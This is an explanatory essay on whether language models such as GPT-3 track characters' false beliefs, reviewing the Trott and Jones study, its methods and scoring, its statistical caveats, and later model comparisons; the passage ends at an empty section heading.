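# Cameron Jones and Sean Trott on Language Models and the False Belief Task

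## The false belief task and the question behind the study

In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), Trott, Jones and colleagues tested whether a program that learns from text can keep track of what the characters in a story believe. They gave the same short stories to several hundred people and to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and compared the answers. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than the people, and its predictions did not fully account for how the people answered. They concluded that exposure to language may explain part of how humans come to reason about other minds, but that something else must explain the rest.

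Sean Trott and Cameron Jones were equal first authors, with Tyler Chang, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen as co-authors. All five were then in the Department of Cognitive Science at the University of California, San Diego. The article appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* in July 2023. The false belief task it uses is forty years older and comes from research on small children.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability, or family of abilities, to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, interest in how children acquire it grew after David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have it. Preschoolers in North America and Europe usually grasp first that two people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that a person can be ignorant of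 a fact, and then that a person can believe something false. Understanding that someone can feel one way and look another comes later still. Trott and his co-authors studied only belief attribution, or working out what another person believes. They chose this narrow focus because scores on one test of theory of mind often fail to predict scores on another, which makes it doubtful that the tests all measure the same thing.

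### Maxi and the chocolate

True beliefs make a poor test of belief attribution. If Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, and it is, a child can point to the right place without knowing what Maxi believes. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner avoided this problem with a story in which Maxi's belief is false. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) retell a version of it in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Maxi and his mother store some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes to the playground. While he is out, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

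He will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know the chocolate is gone. None of the three- to four-year-olds in Wimmer and Perner's sample answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

Forgetting does not explain most of the errors. According to the abstract of the 1983 article, available through PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. Wimmer and Perner also continued the stories. The character who had missed the move now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. A child who understands the character's false belief should expect him to send the friend to the old, empty place and the rival to the new one, where the object actually is. Children who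 had answered the first question correctly got this right 85% of the time, regardless of age. They could evidently combine a belief with an intention, which lucky guesses on the first question would not explain.

Younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, and so score below chance. Children in every culture that researchers have studied move from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years, though some do so sooner than others. Researchers later simplified the task by using two dolls, Sally and Anne, and have since tried variants on infants, adults, apes and computer models. Critics of the task include Bloom and German (2000), who pointed out that even a child who already knows that beliefs can be false must follow and remember a lot to solve it.

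### Where the ability comes from

We know roughly when children start to pass, but researchers have long disputed why. The San Diego group designed their study to provide evidence on this question.

One answer, which Leslie (1994) helped to develop, is that humans evolved an innate mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. The most direct evidence would be success in infants too young to have learned much from other people, and some experiments seem to provide it. Infants in their second year, or younger, look longer when a person who didn't see an object being moved goes straight to its real location, as if this surprised them. If these infants do understand false beliefs, there must be another reason why three-year-olds fail the Maxi task. Defenders of early understanding argue that the difficulty lies in answering, because the child has to resist the urge to point at the chocolate,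 and that kind of self-control matures at around four or five.

The infant findings are uncertain, however. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, review many failures to replicate them, along with simpler explanations, such as a rule that people go where they last saw an object. Most researchers still regard theory of mind as an achievement of the preschool years.

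The other answers appeal to experience. Children might learn about minds by dealing with people, or from language. The language exposure hypothesis says that people learn to reason about beliefs partly from hearing language, especially talk about minds. More than one of these accounts could be true, since an inborn mechanism could still need talk to trigger it. The effects of social experience and language are also hard to separate, because children hear most of their language from people who are feeding, playing with or arguing with them.

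Deaf children born to hearing parents often have little access to language in their early years, and some have reached only in adolescence the false belief milestones that hearing children reach before school. De Villiers and de Villiers report that the delay persists on tests that use almost no words, so trouble understanding the question cannot fully explain it. In one of the studies they review, the deaf children matched hearing children on tests of self-control but still lagged on false belief. In Nicaragua, where deaf children at special boarding schools invented a sign language over several decades, the first generation had few grammatical means of expressing another person's perspective. Signers who could not express what someone thought failed a nonverbal false belief test even as adults. These findings fit the language exposure hypothesis, but a child cut off from speech is also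 cut off from a good deal of family life, and these comparisons cannot show which loss causes the delay.

### What children could learn from talk

Supporters of the hypothesis have proposed three things in language that might teach a child about beliefs. The first is mental-state verbs such as "know" and "believe". Nobody can point to a belief, so a child who keeps hearing these verbs has reason to wonder what they refer to. The second is conversation, because people who talk to each other often find that they know and think different things. The evidence for this includes a difference between cultures. Parents in China talk to their children more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. Chinese children tend to understand ignorance before they understand differences of belief, and American children tend to learn them in the opposite order.

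The most researched proposal concerns grammar. In "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", the words after "thought" form a sentence complement, a clause that gives what somebody thinks or says. The whole sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Other kinds of clause do not work like this. Someone who says "Mary relaxed after Fred went to the movies" is committed to Fred having gone. Complements therefore give a child a way to represent a false statement and attribute it to someone else.

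Three-year-olds find the format difficult. In one of de Villiers's tests, a woman says she found her slipper, but the picture shows it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman *said* she found, three-year-olds answer "mouse", while four-year-olds answer "slipper".

Children who understand complements tend to pass false belief tasks in English, German, Danish, Mandarin and American Sign Language, though the link looks weaker in Cantonese. This correlation could also arise because understanding beliefs helps children master the grammar. Studies that follow the same children over time help show which comes first. Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers tested 28 children over a year and expected false belief understanding to come first, but found that complements did. The 2025 study by de Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children from preschools in Texas and Florida. At the start of the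 school year, self-control, vocabulary and complements all contributed to false belief scores; by the end, complements made the largest direct contribution. These studies are still weaker evidence than an experiment, because a third ability could drive both skills. General language ability may also matter more than complements in particular, since ten of the 18 studies that compared them favoured general ability.

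Causal evidence has to come from training studies, in which researchers give some children extra exposure to a form of language and give others something different. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg published a training study of children aged three to nearly five. One group practised sentence complements, another practised false belief tasks directly, and a third practised relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another but do not report what anyone thinks or says. The first two groups improved on false belief and the relative-clause group did not. In the same year, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) reported in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* that three-year-olds improved after three sessions of either conversation that shifted between perspectives on deceptive objects without using mental-state words, or practice with complements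 and no deceptive objects. Children who saw the deceptive objects without the accompanying talk did not improve.

These experiments have flaws that limit what they can prove. In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues re-examined the materials. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement group had heard only two genuine complements in training, since most of the sentences quoted speech directly ("The boy says, 'I kissed Grover'"). Lohmann and Tomasello's conversation group, which was supposed to hear no complements, appears to have heard a complement sixteen times. The tests after training also contained complements. Hale and Tager-Flusberg, for example, asked children what they had thought a box held when they first saw it. Training might therefore have helped the children follow the question without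 teaching them anything about beliefs.

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues then ran a better-controlled version with 76 English three-year-olds. They randomly assigned the children to three groups, which did the same activities with the same puppets, trick objects and picture books but heard different sentences: "That's a tiger", "I think that that's a tiger" or "He thinks that that's a tiger". No complements appeared in the false belief tests. Children who heard the "I" sentences improved more than those who heard the plain ones (p = 0.02), and the gain was larger for children who had started with a weak grasp of complements. The "he" sentences gave no reliable advantage over the plain ones, although many researchers had expected them to help more. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues call this strong support for a causal effect. It seems fairer to call it moderate, because only one of the two complement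 groups improved reliably more than the plain-sentence group, and the two complement groups did not differ reliably from each other.

So language probably helps cause children's understanding of false beliefs. But no study of children can show how much language could do by itself. Every child in the training groups already had a human brain, a body and three years of experience with other people, and the training sentences may have worked only because they built on something the child already had. Testing what language can teach on its own would require a learner that had only language.

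### A learner with nothing but text

A language model comes close to that. It is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words before them, and in its basic form it learns by predicting the next word in ordinary writing. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, use the fragment "I like my coffee with cream and". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At first these probabilities are useless, because the model's internal settings (175 billion of them in the largest version of GPT-3) start out essentially random. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, here "sugar", and adjusts each setting slightly so that "sugar" would have scored higher. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of words, without anyone labeling the text or supplying rules of grammar.

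In this way, the model learns language statistics, the patterns in which words occur together and in what order. Early language models did little more than record which words tended to follow a short string of others, which does not help fill in a blank when the answer depends on who left the room four sentences earlier. Modern models represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, so what they learn about "cat" carries over to "kitten" and to sentences that were not in their training data. They also have a mechanism called attention, which passes information between the words of a passage. When the model reaches "Sean thinks the book is in the", its representation of the final "the" can include information from much earlier in the story.

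Learning to predict text might produce something that looks like belief attribution, because people write the text, and in their stories characters who missed an event generally act as though it had not happened. Keeping track of who saw what would help a program predict such stories. Only testing can show whether training on prediction teaches a program to do this.

A language model is useful in the dispute about children because it has no body, has never talked with anyone in order to be understood, and was designed without any built-in notion of people or beliefs. If it still responds to what a character knows, the patterns in text must be enough to produce that response. This would contradict the view that language could never be enough, though it would not show that children learn the same way.

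### The two questions

Trott and colleagues first wanted to know whether GPT-3 is sensitive to what a character knows. A summary for general readers on the Cognitive Science Society's website gives an example. You are waiting for a train with a friend. While the friend is in the bathroom, you move the tickets from their suitcase to your backpack. The researchers give the model this story followed by "your friend thinks the tickets are in the", and measure the probabilities it assigns to "suitcase" and "backpack". They then change the story only so that the friend watches you move the tickets. The model is sensitive to the friend's knowledge if this change reliably shifts the probabilities towards "backpack". This is a weaker standard than answering correctly, since a model could favour "backpack" in both versions, but less strongly in the first.

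If GPT-3 passed, that would weaken the claim that belief attribution requires an inborn mechanism or experience beyond language. A sceptic could also treat the result as evidence that the test is not a valid measure of belief attribution.

The study also asked whether GPT-3's predictions fully account for human answers. Adults make mistakes on these stories too, so the researchers collected answers from real people instead of assuming a perfect score. The question was whether knowing if the character saw the move still helps predict people's answers once the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two places are taken into account. If it doesn't, the kind of language statistics GPT-3 has learned might be all that people need for this task. If it does, people are using something the model doesn't have, whether they were born with it or got it from experience beyond language.

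## How GPT-3 and people were tested, and how they scored

Trott and colleagues wrote twelve new stories for the experiment instead of using the existing ones about Maxi or Sally and Anne. GPT-3's training text very probably included those stories and their answers, so the model could have completed them from memory. New characters and objects make that much less likely, although the basic plot is still Wimmer and Perner's.

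### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In one story, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. While Sean is in the kitchen getting a snack, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean then returns to continue reading. The box is the Start location and the basket is the End location. Sean didn't see the move, so this is a False Belief version and the correct answer is "box". In the True Belief version, Sean is there when Anna moves the book, and the correct answer is "basket".

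The other stories follow the same pattern. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it.

Each passage is missing its last word. Half of the versions have an explicit Knowledge Cue, "Sean thinks the book is in the", which mentions a belief. The other half have an implicit one, "Sean goes to get the book from the", which describes only an action, so the reader must infer the belief.

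The sweater introduces the basket before the book goes into it, so that every passage can mention each location exactly twice. A program therefore could not choose an answer by picking the more frequent word. The versions also vary which location the passage mentions first and which last. With two options each for Knowledge State, Knowledge Cue, first mention and last mention, every story has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, and the twelve stories make 192 passages.

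Because of this balancing, simple rules score exactly 50%. A program that always picked the last-mentioned location would be right on half of the passages of each type. One that always named the object's real location, as three-year-olds tend to, would get only the True Belief passages right. To do better than 50%, a program has to answer differently depending on whether the character saw the move. It might still do so for a shallow reason, by reacting to the wording that shows Sean was away. Balancing cannot remove that wording without removing the difference between true and false belief.

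### Turning a prediction into a score

Of the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to possible next words, the researchers used only two, one for the Start word and one for the End word, and combined them into a single number:

log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

As an invented example, suppose that after "Sean thinks the book is in the", the model gives "box" (the Start location) a probability of 0.30 and "basket" (the End location) a probability of 0.10. The natural logarithms are about −1.2 and −2.3, so the log-odds, which is the difference between them, is about 1.1. The log-odds is positive when the Start location is more probable, negative when the End location is more probable, and zero when they are equally probable. The remaining probability of 0.60, spread over all other words, does not affect the score. A log-odds of 1.1 counts as correct if Sean missed the move and wrong if he watched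 it.

Now suppose that in the True Belief version the model gives "box" 0.24 and "basket" 0.12. The log-odds fall to about 0.7, which counts as evidence of sensitivity because the shift is in the right direction. But the log-odds are still above zero, so the model gets this passage wrong.

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. When the word for a location was split into more than one token, the researchers added the tokens' log probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities.

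### The people who took the test

For comparison, the team recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each a dollar. Each person read only one passage, so nobody could improve with practice or work out the pattern from earlier trials. They read at their own pace and then, on a new page, typed one word to complete the final sentence.

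The procedure differed slightly between people and GPT-3, which gave the model an advantage in memory. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), who reused the data in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, point out that people could not look back at the passage, whereas GPT-3 has all of it available when it predicts the last word.

After completing the sentence, each person answered two factual questions, as attention checks, about where the object was at the start of the story and where it was at the end. The researchers excluded 13 people who were not native speakers of English, 513 who got at least one check wrong, and 17 whose answer named neither location. That left 613 people, or about three per passage. The researchers had preregistered these rules, or recorded them in advance, so they could not have chosen them afterwards to improve the human score.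 Even so, the attention checks removed 44% of the people recruited.

### The scores

The main test used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, which OpenAI had trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It favoured the correct location in 143 of the 192 passages (74.5%). Guessing would get about 96. The 613 people were right 82.7% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large between the two scores (p = 0.008).

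People could type any word, while the log-odds method in effect limited GPT-3 to two. To make the comparison fairer, Trott and colleagues also had the model generate the missing word. Its accuracy was 73.4%, which differed from its log-odds result by only two passages, so the scoring method had little effect.

GPT-3 was also sensitive to Knowledge State. Its log-odds was lower when the character had seen the move, as it should be. To test whether the difference was reliable, the researchers fitted two statistical models to the log-odds, one with Knowledge State and one without, and compared their fit using a chi-squared value. When the models differ by one variable, a value above 3.8 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The value for Knowledge State was 18.6. The effect appeared with both kinds of Knowledge Cue, although GPT-3 also favoured the Start location whenever the last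 sentence contained "thinks".

Smaller models did much worse, and the smallest were no better than chance. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, which by outside estimates ranged from about 350 million parameters to 175 billion. The plain davinci, a base model trained only to predict text, produced the correct word in 60.4% of passages. An early draft of the paper gave 61% as the main result because the team had tested davinci at that stage.

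Jones and colleagues report log-odds accuracies of 51% for ada, 46% for babbage, 48% for curie and 61% for davinci. They found a reliable increase with size (p = 0.006), but all of it came between curie and davinci, and the three smaller models scored around chance. These four results are not enough to show how steeply accuracy would keep rising with size. Size is also not the only factor, since text-davinci-002 scored 13 points higher than davinci, which is estimated to be the same size but had no instruction tuning.

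### How secure the human lead is

The human score depends heavily on whether people who failed the attention checks are counted. With them included, participants who named one of the two locations were right 73.1% of the time, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. For the average to drop so far, those who failed the checks must have been right no more than about 62% of the time.

Trott and colleagues prefer the filtered figure because the checks screen out bots and people who had not understood the passage. This is sensible, since the study is meant to measure what people can do when they have read the story, and responses from bots or workers who skipped to the end don't help measure that. The excluded group performed poorly, as one would expect if many of them were not really reading.

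But the checks probably removed more than careless participants. To pass both, a person had to remember two locations and which came first, and this kind of memory also helps with the false belief question, as Bloom and German pointed out in their criticism of the task. The checks may therefore have selected people who were better at the task, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the human score.

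The checks also came after the story, which is a problem because one version of a story may be harder to remember than the other. If more people failed after reading the False Belief version, for example, the people left in the two conditions would no longer be comparable. For this reason, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, urge extreme caution about dropping people who fail. Researchers can avoid the problem by running the check before the conditions diverge. Here, they could have first tested people's attention on an unrelated passage.

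GPT-3 passed both checks on 86% of items, or about 165 of the 192 passages, while 55% of the native speakers in the human sample passed both. It was therefore better at reporting the plain facts than the unfiltered group of people. Failed checks cannot explain all 49 of its wrong answers about beliefs, because it failed a check on only about 27 passages. In at least 22 cases, GPT-3 could say where the object had been and where it was now, but still favoured the wrong place for the character to look.

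The comparison is uneven because GPT-3's 74.5% includes those 27 passages, while the human 82.7% excludes people who failed a check. Scoring GPT-3 only on passages where it passed both checks would treat the two alike, and would put its accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 87%, depending on how often its factual errors and belief errors fell on the same passages. People who had evidently followed the story did score higher than GPT-3 did overall, but the exact size of the gap, about eight points, is not very informative.

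### Testing whether GPT-3 accounts for the human answers

The researchers also wanted to know whether the patterns GPT-3 has learned are enough to explain how people answer. Accuracy cannot settle this, because two test-takers can get the same score by making different mistakes, and a model with a lower score could still predict quite well which passages people find difficult. The researchers therefore used a separate test, called a distributional baseline.

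They began with a statistical model that predicts whether a person will answer with the Start or the End location. Its predictors were GPT-3's log-odds for the passage that person read and control variables, such as which location the passage mentioned first. They then added Knowledge State as a predictor and compared the two versions. If GPT-3's log-odds already contained everything about the character's knowledge that affects people's answers, adding Knowledge State would hardly improve the fit.

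Suppose GPT-3 gives exactly the same log-odds for two passages, one where Sean saw the move and one where he did not. If people relied only on what GPT-3 has learned, they should choose "box" equally often in both. If they choose it more often when Sean was away, his absence affects them in a way that GPT-3's prediction does not capture.

Adding Knowledge State improved the fit, with a chi-squared value of 30.4. Jones and colleagues report a value of 31.7 without GPT-3's log-odds in the model, so accounting for GPT-3's predictions barely weakened the evidence that people respond to what the character knows. Chi-squared measures the strength of the evidence, so these figures do not give the share of the human effect that GPT-3 explains. When Trott and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 41 other models, the best of which also scored 74.5%, Knowledge State improved the fit for every model.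 But they used the same 613 people's answers, so any distortion from the attention checks would affect both studies.

### When the control is noisy

This kind of test can also mislead when the variable being controlled for is measured imperfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain this in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with an invented example. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so ice cream sales rise and fall with drownings, although neither causes the other. If a researcher controls for the recorded temperature, the link disappears. If the researcher has only people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which are a rough guide to the temperature, controlling for them removes just part of the link. Ice cream then still seems to have a connection with drowning that heat cannot explain. Westfall and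 Yarkoni simulated this situation 10,000 times with 120 observations each, and the false connection turned up 92% of the time. Collecting more data makes the mistake more likely, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the part of the link that the ratings failed to remove.

In the false belief study, GPT-3's log-odds play the same role as the heat ratings: they are an imperfect measure of everything a reader could learn from language statistics. For instance, GPT-3 might give "box" a higher probability than "basket" just because "box" is a more common word, regardless of what Sean saw. Knowledge State has no measurement error, because the researchers set it themselves. So even if people did answer using only language statistics, Knowledge State could still improve the fit by compensating for the error in GPT-3's log-odds.

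How serious this is depends on how noisy the log-odds are, which the study did not measure. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, the rate of false findings ranges from barely above the usual 5% to near certainty. The baseline result is therefore good evidence that GPT-3's predictions do not fully account for the human answers, but weaker evidence that no language statistics could. Trott and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to language statistics as GPT-3 reflects them. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical methods that estimate the measurement error and allow for it. Researchers could estimate this error for a language model by wording each passage in several ways and measuring how much the log-odds vary when the character's knowledge stays the same.

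## What the scores say about learning from language alone

GPT-3's scores support two conclusions. The much firmer one is that text alone can produce at least some sensitivity to what people believe. A single success is enough to show this, provided that GPT-3 was trained only on text.

The other conclusion is that people use something GPT-3 lacks, since GPT-3 scored lower than people and did not fully account for their answers. This inference is weaker, because a better learner might get more from the same text than GPT-3 did.

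Trott and colleagues word this second conclusion in two ways in the 2023 article. In the abstract, they write that besides learning from language, "other mechanisms are also responsible" for the human ability. In the discussion, they limit the claim to language statistics "insofar as those statistics are reflected in GPT-3". The data support the narrower claim, but the broader one would require some reason to think that GPT-3 had learned nearly everything about beliefs that can be learned from text.

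### More words than a child hears

Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten. GPT-3's training text contained more than 200 billion words, roughly 1,800 to 6,700 times as many as a child hears by that age.

This difference weakens the first conclusion as a claim about children. If a learner needs 200 billion words to become sensitive to beliefs, children must be doing something else. But the difference seems to strengthen the second conclusion, since GPT-3 fell short of people despite having far more text than any of them, as Jones and Trott note in the abstract.

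They have a partial reply on the first point. A larger learner may need less text, and in their tests the larger models did better. By one estimate, the adult human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, some 850 times the number of parameters in GPT-3, so a brain might manage with much less text. They call this comparison difficult and problematic. Children may also learn more from each word because they hear it while looking at the things and people it describes. That would explain how they learn from so few words, but they would not be learning from language alone.

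Training models on only as many words as a child hears would test whether they still become sensitive to beliefs. Trott and colleagues recommended such experiments in 2023. Their later work has not settled the question, because it also used models trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

### The training of text-davinci-002

The first conclusion also depends on GPT-3 having learned only from text. Many companies finish training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards answers that would get high ratings. Such a model learns from human approval as well as from language statistics. Trott and his co-authors say in a footnote that they left out such models for this reason. But text-davinci-002, the model behind their main result, was instruction-tuned.

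By OpenAI's account, text-davinci-002 technically met the rule. Commenters on the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cite the company's model index, which lists text-davinci-002 as a supervised fine-tuning model. OpenAI trained it further on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also distinguishes it from the next version, text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

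Human judgement still influenced how these models were trained. In a note quoted in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had trained them with "the same human feedback data" as its reinforcement learning models. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, added that the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate answers shaped by it.

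The original davinci, a base model, scored 13 points lower than text-davinci-002. If that whole difference came from human ratings, text prediction alone would have produced a much less impressive result. But the two models differ in more than instruction tuning. The original davinci learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Text-davinci-002 belongs to a later series, which OpenAI trained on a blend of text and computer code, according to a copy of the company's index in *GPT-3.5*. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Fine-tuning on good answers is also a form of text prediction, though people have picked the text. The objection is therefore fair, but to answer it, researchers would need models whose makers publish a base version and a tuned version side by side, rather than OpenAI's.

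### Forty-one more models

In July 2026, Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and James Michaelov published a repeat of their original study with two new colleagues, Samuel Taylor and Pamela Rivière, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. OpenAI had by then withdrawn text-davinci-002, so no one could rerun the first experiment. The new study used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. It used the same passages, log-odds measure and answers from 613 people as before.

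Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to Knowledge State, all in the right direction. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold than usual because 41 tests at the ordinary one would produce about two false positives by chance. Average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best score was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's.

The best-performing models were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, including the base version, so a model without instruction tuning can do about as well on these passages as text-davinci-002 did. Across the whole sample, instruction tuning made no reliable difference once the analysis controlled for model size and the amount of training text. The researchers also tested whether the sentence-completion format had put the tuned models at a disadvantage. When they rephrased the passages as questions in each model's own chat format, the average for the 21 tuned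 models rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best ones did not improve. Together these results greatly weaken the instruction-tuning objection. The passages were unpublished when OpenAI trained GPT-3, whereas the newer models' training data could include online copies, though the newer models' scores are no higher than GPT-3's and so give little sign of this.

Each tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy, but the pattern is too uneven to predict what size of model would match the human score. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models through an online service, five of them with 70 billion parameters or slightly more. All seven were sensitive to Knowledge State, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the best of the smaller models.

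None of the 48 models fully accounted for the human answers. In the main sample, whether the character saw the move changed people's answers much more than it changed any model's. The best model explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages. Only about three people read each passage, so much of that variation is chance and no model could have explained all of it. Larger models predicted the human answers better, including differences between passages that had nothing to do with what the character knew.

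These failures make the second conclusion stronger than it was in 2023, because a quirk of GPT-3 can't explain them all. But the 48 models aren't independent tests, since they all learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, and models from the same family tended to give similar answers. A learner with a different design might learn more from the same text, so the paper's claims cover only the models tested.

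### Different routes to the same answer

Even if a model matched people on every passage, that would not show that people learn about beliefs from language. Trott and colleagues point out that people might rely on an inborn capacity to understand one another, while a model learns to imitate the behaviour it produces from what people write. Text would then contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour even if no child learned it from language.

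One way to check whether people and models reach their answers differently is to compare where they go wrong across many tests. Jones and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 with human participants on each task in EPITOME, a set of six tasks that psychologists had designed for people.

| Task | What it asks | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Belief | Where a character thinks a moved object is | 74% | 83% |
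| Recursive Mindreading | What one character believes about another's beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 84% |
| Short Story | What the characters in a Hemingway story feel, and why | 62% | 46% |
| Strange Stories | Why a character says something that isn't literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect Request | Whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 50% | 63% |
| Scalar Implicature (two experiments) | What "some" implies, given what the speaker has seen | 25%, 45% | 59%, 73% |

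GPT-3 did not differ reliably from people on the Short Story, Strange Stories and Indirect Request tasks. Reading comprehension contributed a good deal to the Short Story result. GPT-3 had a perfect comprehension score, and the quarter of participants who also had a perfect score averaged 57% on the questions about feelings, close to GPT-3's 62%.

GPT-3's match with the human score on indirect requests means little. In an item like those in the task, someone remarks that it is cold in a room where the heater is broken. The remark is probably a request to turn on the heater if the speaker doesn't know it is broken, and probably a complaint if they do. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, so it was right half the time, and the task was too small to reliably distinguish that from the human score.

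GPT-3 was reliably worse than people on the False Belief, Recursive Mindreading and Scalar Implicature tasks. In the Scalar Implicature task, a speaker says that some of three pizzas have cheese in the crust. Listeners can take this to mean "not all" if the speaker has looked at all three, but not if the speaker has checked only two. GPT-3 did not reliably make this distinction. People did in the second experiment but not in the first, whose wording may have been ambiguous. Indirect requests and scalar implicature both require the reader to work out what the speaker knows and then use it to interpret the remark, which may explain GPT-3's trouble with them. Larger base models did no better than small ones on indirect requests or in the second pizza experiment.

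The recursive task gives the clearest sign of different routes. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) describes it in full. Participants read a story and chose which of two continuations fitted it. The answer to a level-three question depended on whether "Elaine knows that Bernard feels that she doesn't know him well enough". Control questions had equally long chains of other relations, such as who owns what.

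Up to level four, GPT-3 was right 86% of the time and people 87%. From level five, GPT-3 was close to guessing, while people stayed above chance through level seven. GPT-3 remained above 80% on the control questions at every level, so the length of the chains alone does not explain its drop. Its probabilities were only weakly related to which questions people found hard (a correlation of 0.14). If people and GPT-3 were using the same information, they should have trouble with the same questions more often than this. The exact level at which GPT-3 starts to fail is uncertain, because there were only four stories, which gave GPT-3 just 16 answers per level, and the researchers chose to group levels one to four after seeing the results.

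### Newer commercial models

All these GPT-3 results are from a model that OpenAI released in 2022, and commercial models have since caught up with people on many such tests. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street and colleagues (2026) wrote seven new stories and asked true-or-false questions involving two to six nested mental states. GPT-4 answered 88.6% correctly and adults 90.4%, with no reliable difference between them. A typical adult probably scored lower than 90.4%, because the researchers collected more than 29,000 responses and scored the majority answer to each statement, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Adults did reliably better than GPT-4 on questions with five nested states. On questions with six, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults 82%, and the researchers describe GPT-4 as exceeding adults, although their own test found no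 reliable difference.

GPT-5, which came out in 2025, does better still. Researchers in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave it a false belief test that asks how likely a character is to look in each place. Adults who know where the object really is overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 put almost 100% on the place where the character believed the object was. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the Strange Stories for models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models also did well on versions of the Sally and Anne task, but they may have learned the pattern because the test is so famous.

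In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the models had to plan actions that would leave someone with a false belief, which is harder to do from memory. GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly as well as people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 points less often than people.

Machines can now reach or pass the human level on several of these tests, but their scores don't show how well they would have done if they had learned from language alone. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the stages that now commonly follow text prediction: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training to reason through problems. Many of the most capable models also learn from images. Companies seldom disclose enough about these stages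 for outsiders to separate their effects.

The study by Street and colleagues includes one pair of models that does allow a comparison. Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and initial training, but only Flan-PaLM was fine-tuned afterwards. On the questions about mental states, PaLM scored 59.3% and Flan-PaLM 84.3%. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model how to answer true-or-false questions, rather than how to reason about minds. PaLM did just as poorly on plain facts from the stories, scoring 59.6% to Flan-PaLM's 93.6%, and it answered "true" far more often when the question offered "true" first. The sentence completions in the false belief study avoid this problem, because a base model is trained to continue text.

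A near-perfect model would also make the distributional baseline hard to interpret. If it always gave the Start location a much higher probability when the character missed the move, and the End location a much higher probability otherwise, its log-odds would carry almost the same information as Knowledge State. The model would then seem to account for the human effect, regardless of how it had acquired its ability. Such a result would be evidence about language only if the model had learned from text alone.

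## Whether the models track beliefs or react to wording

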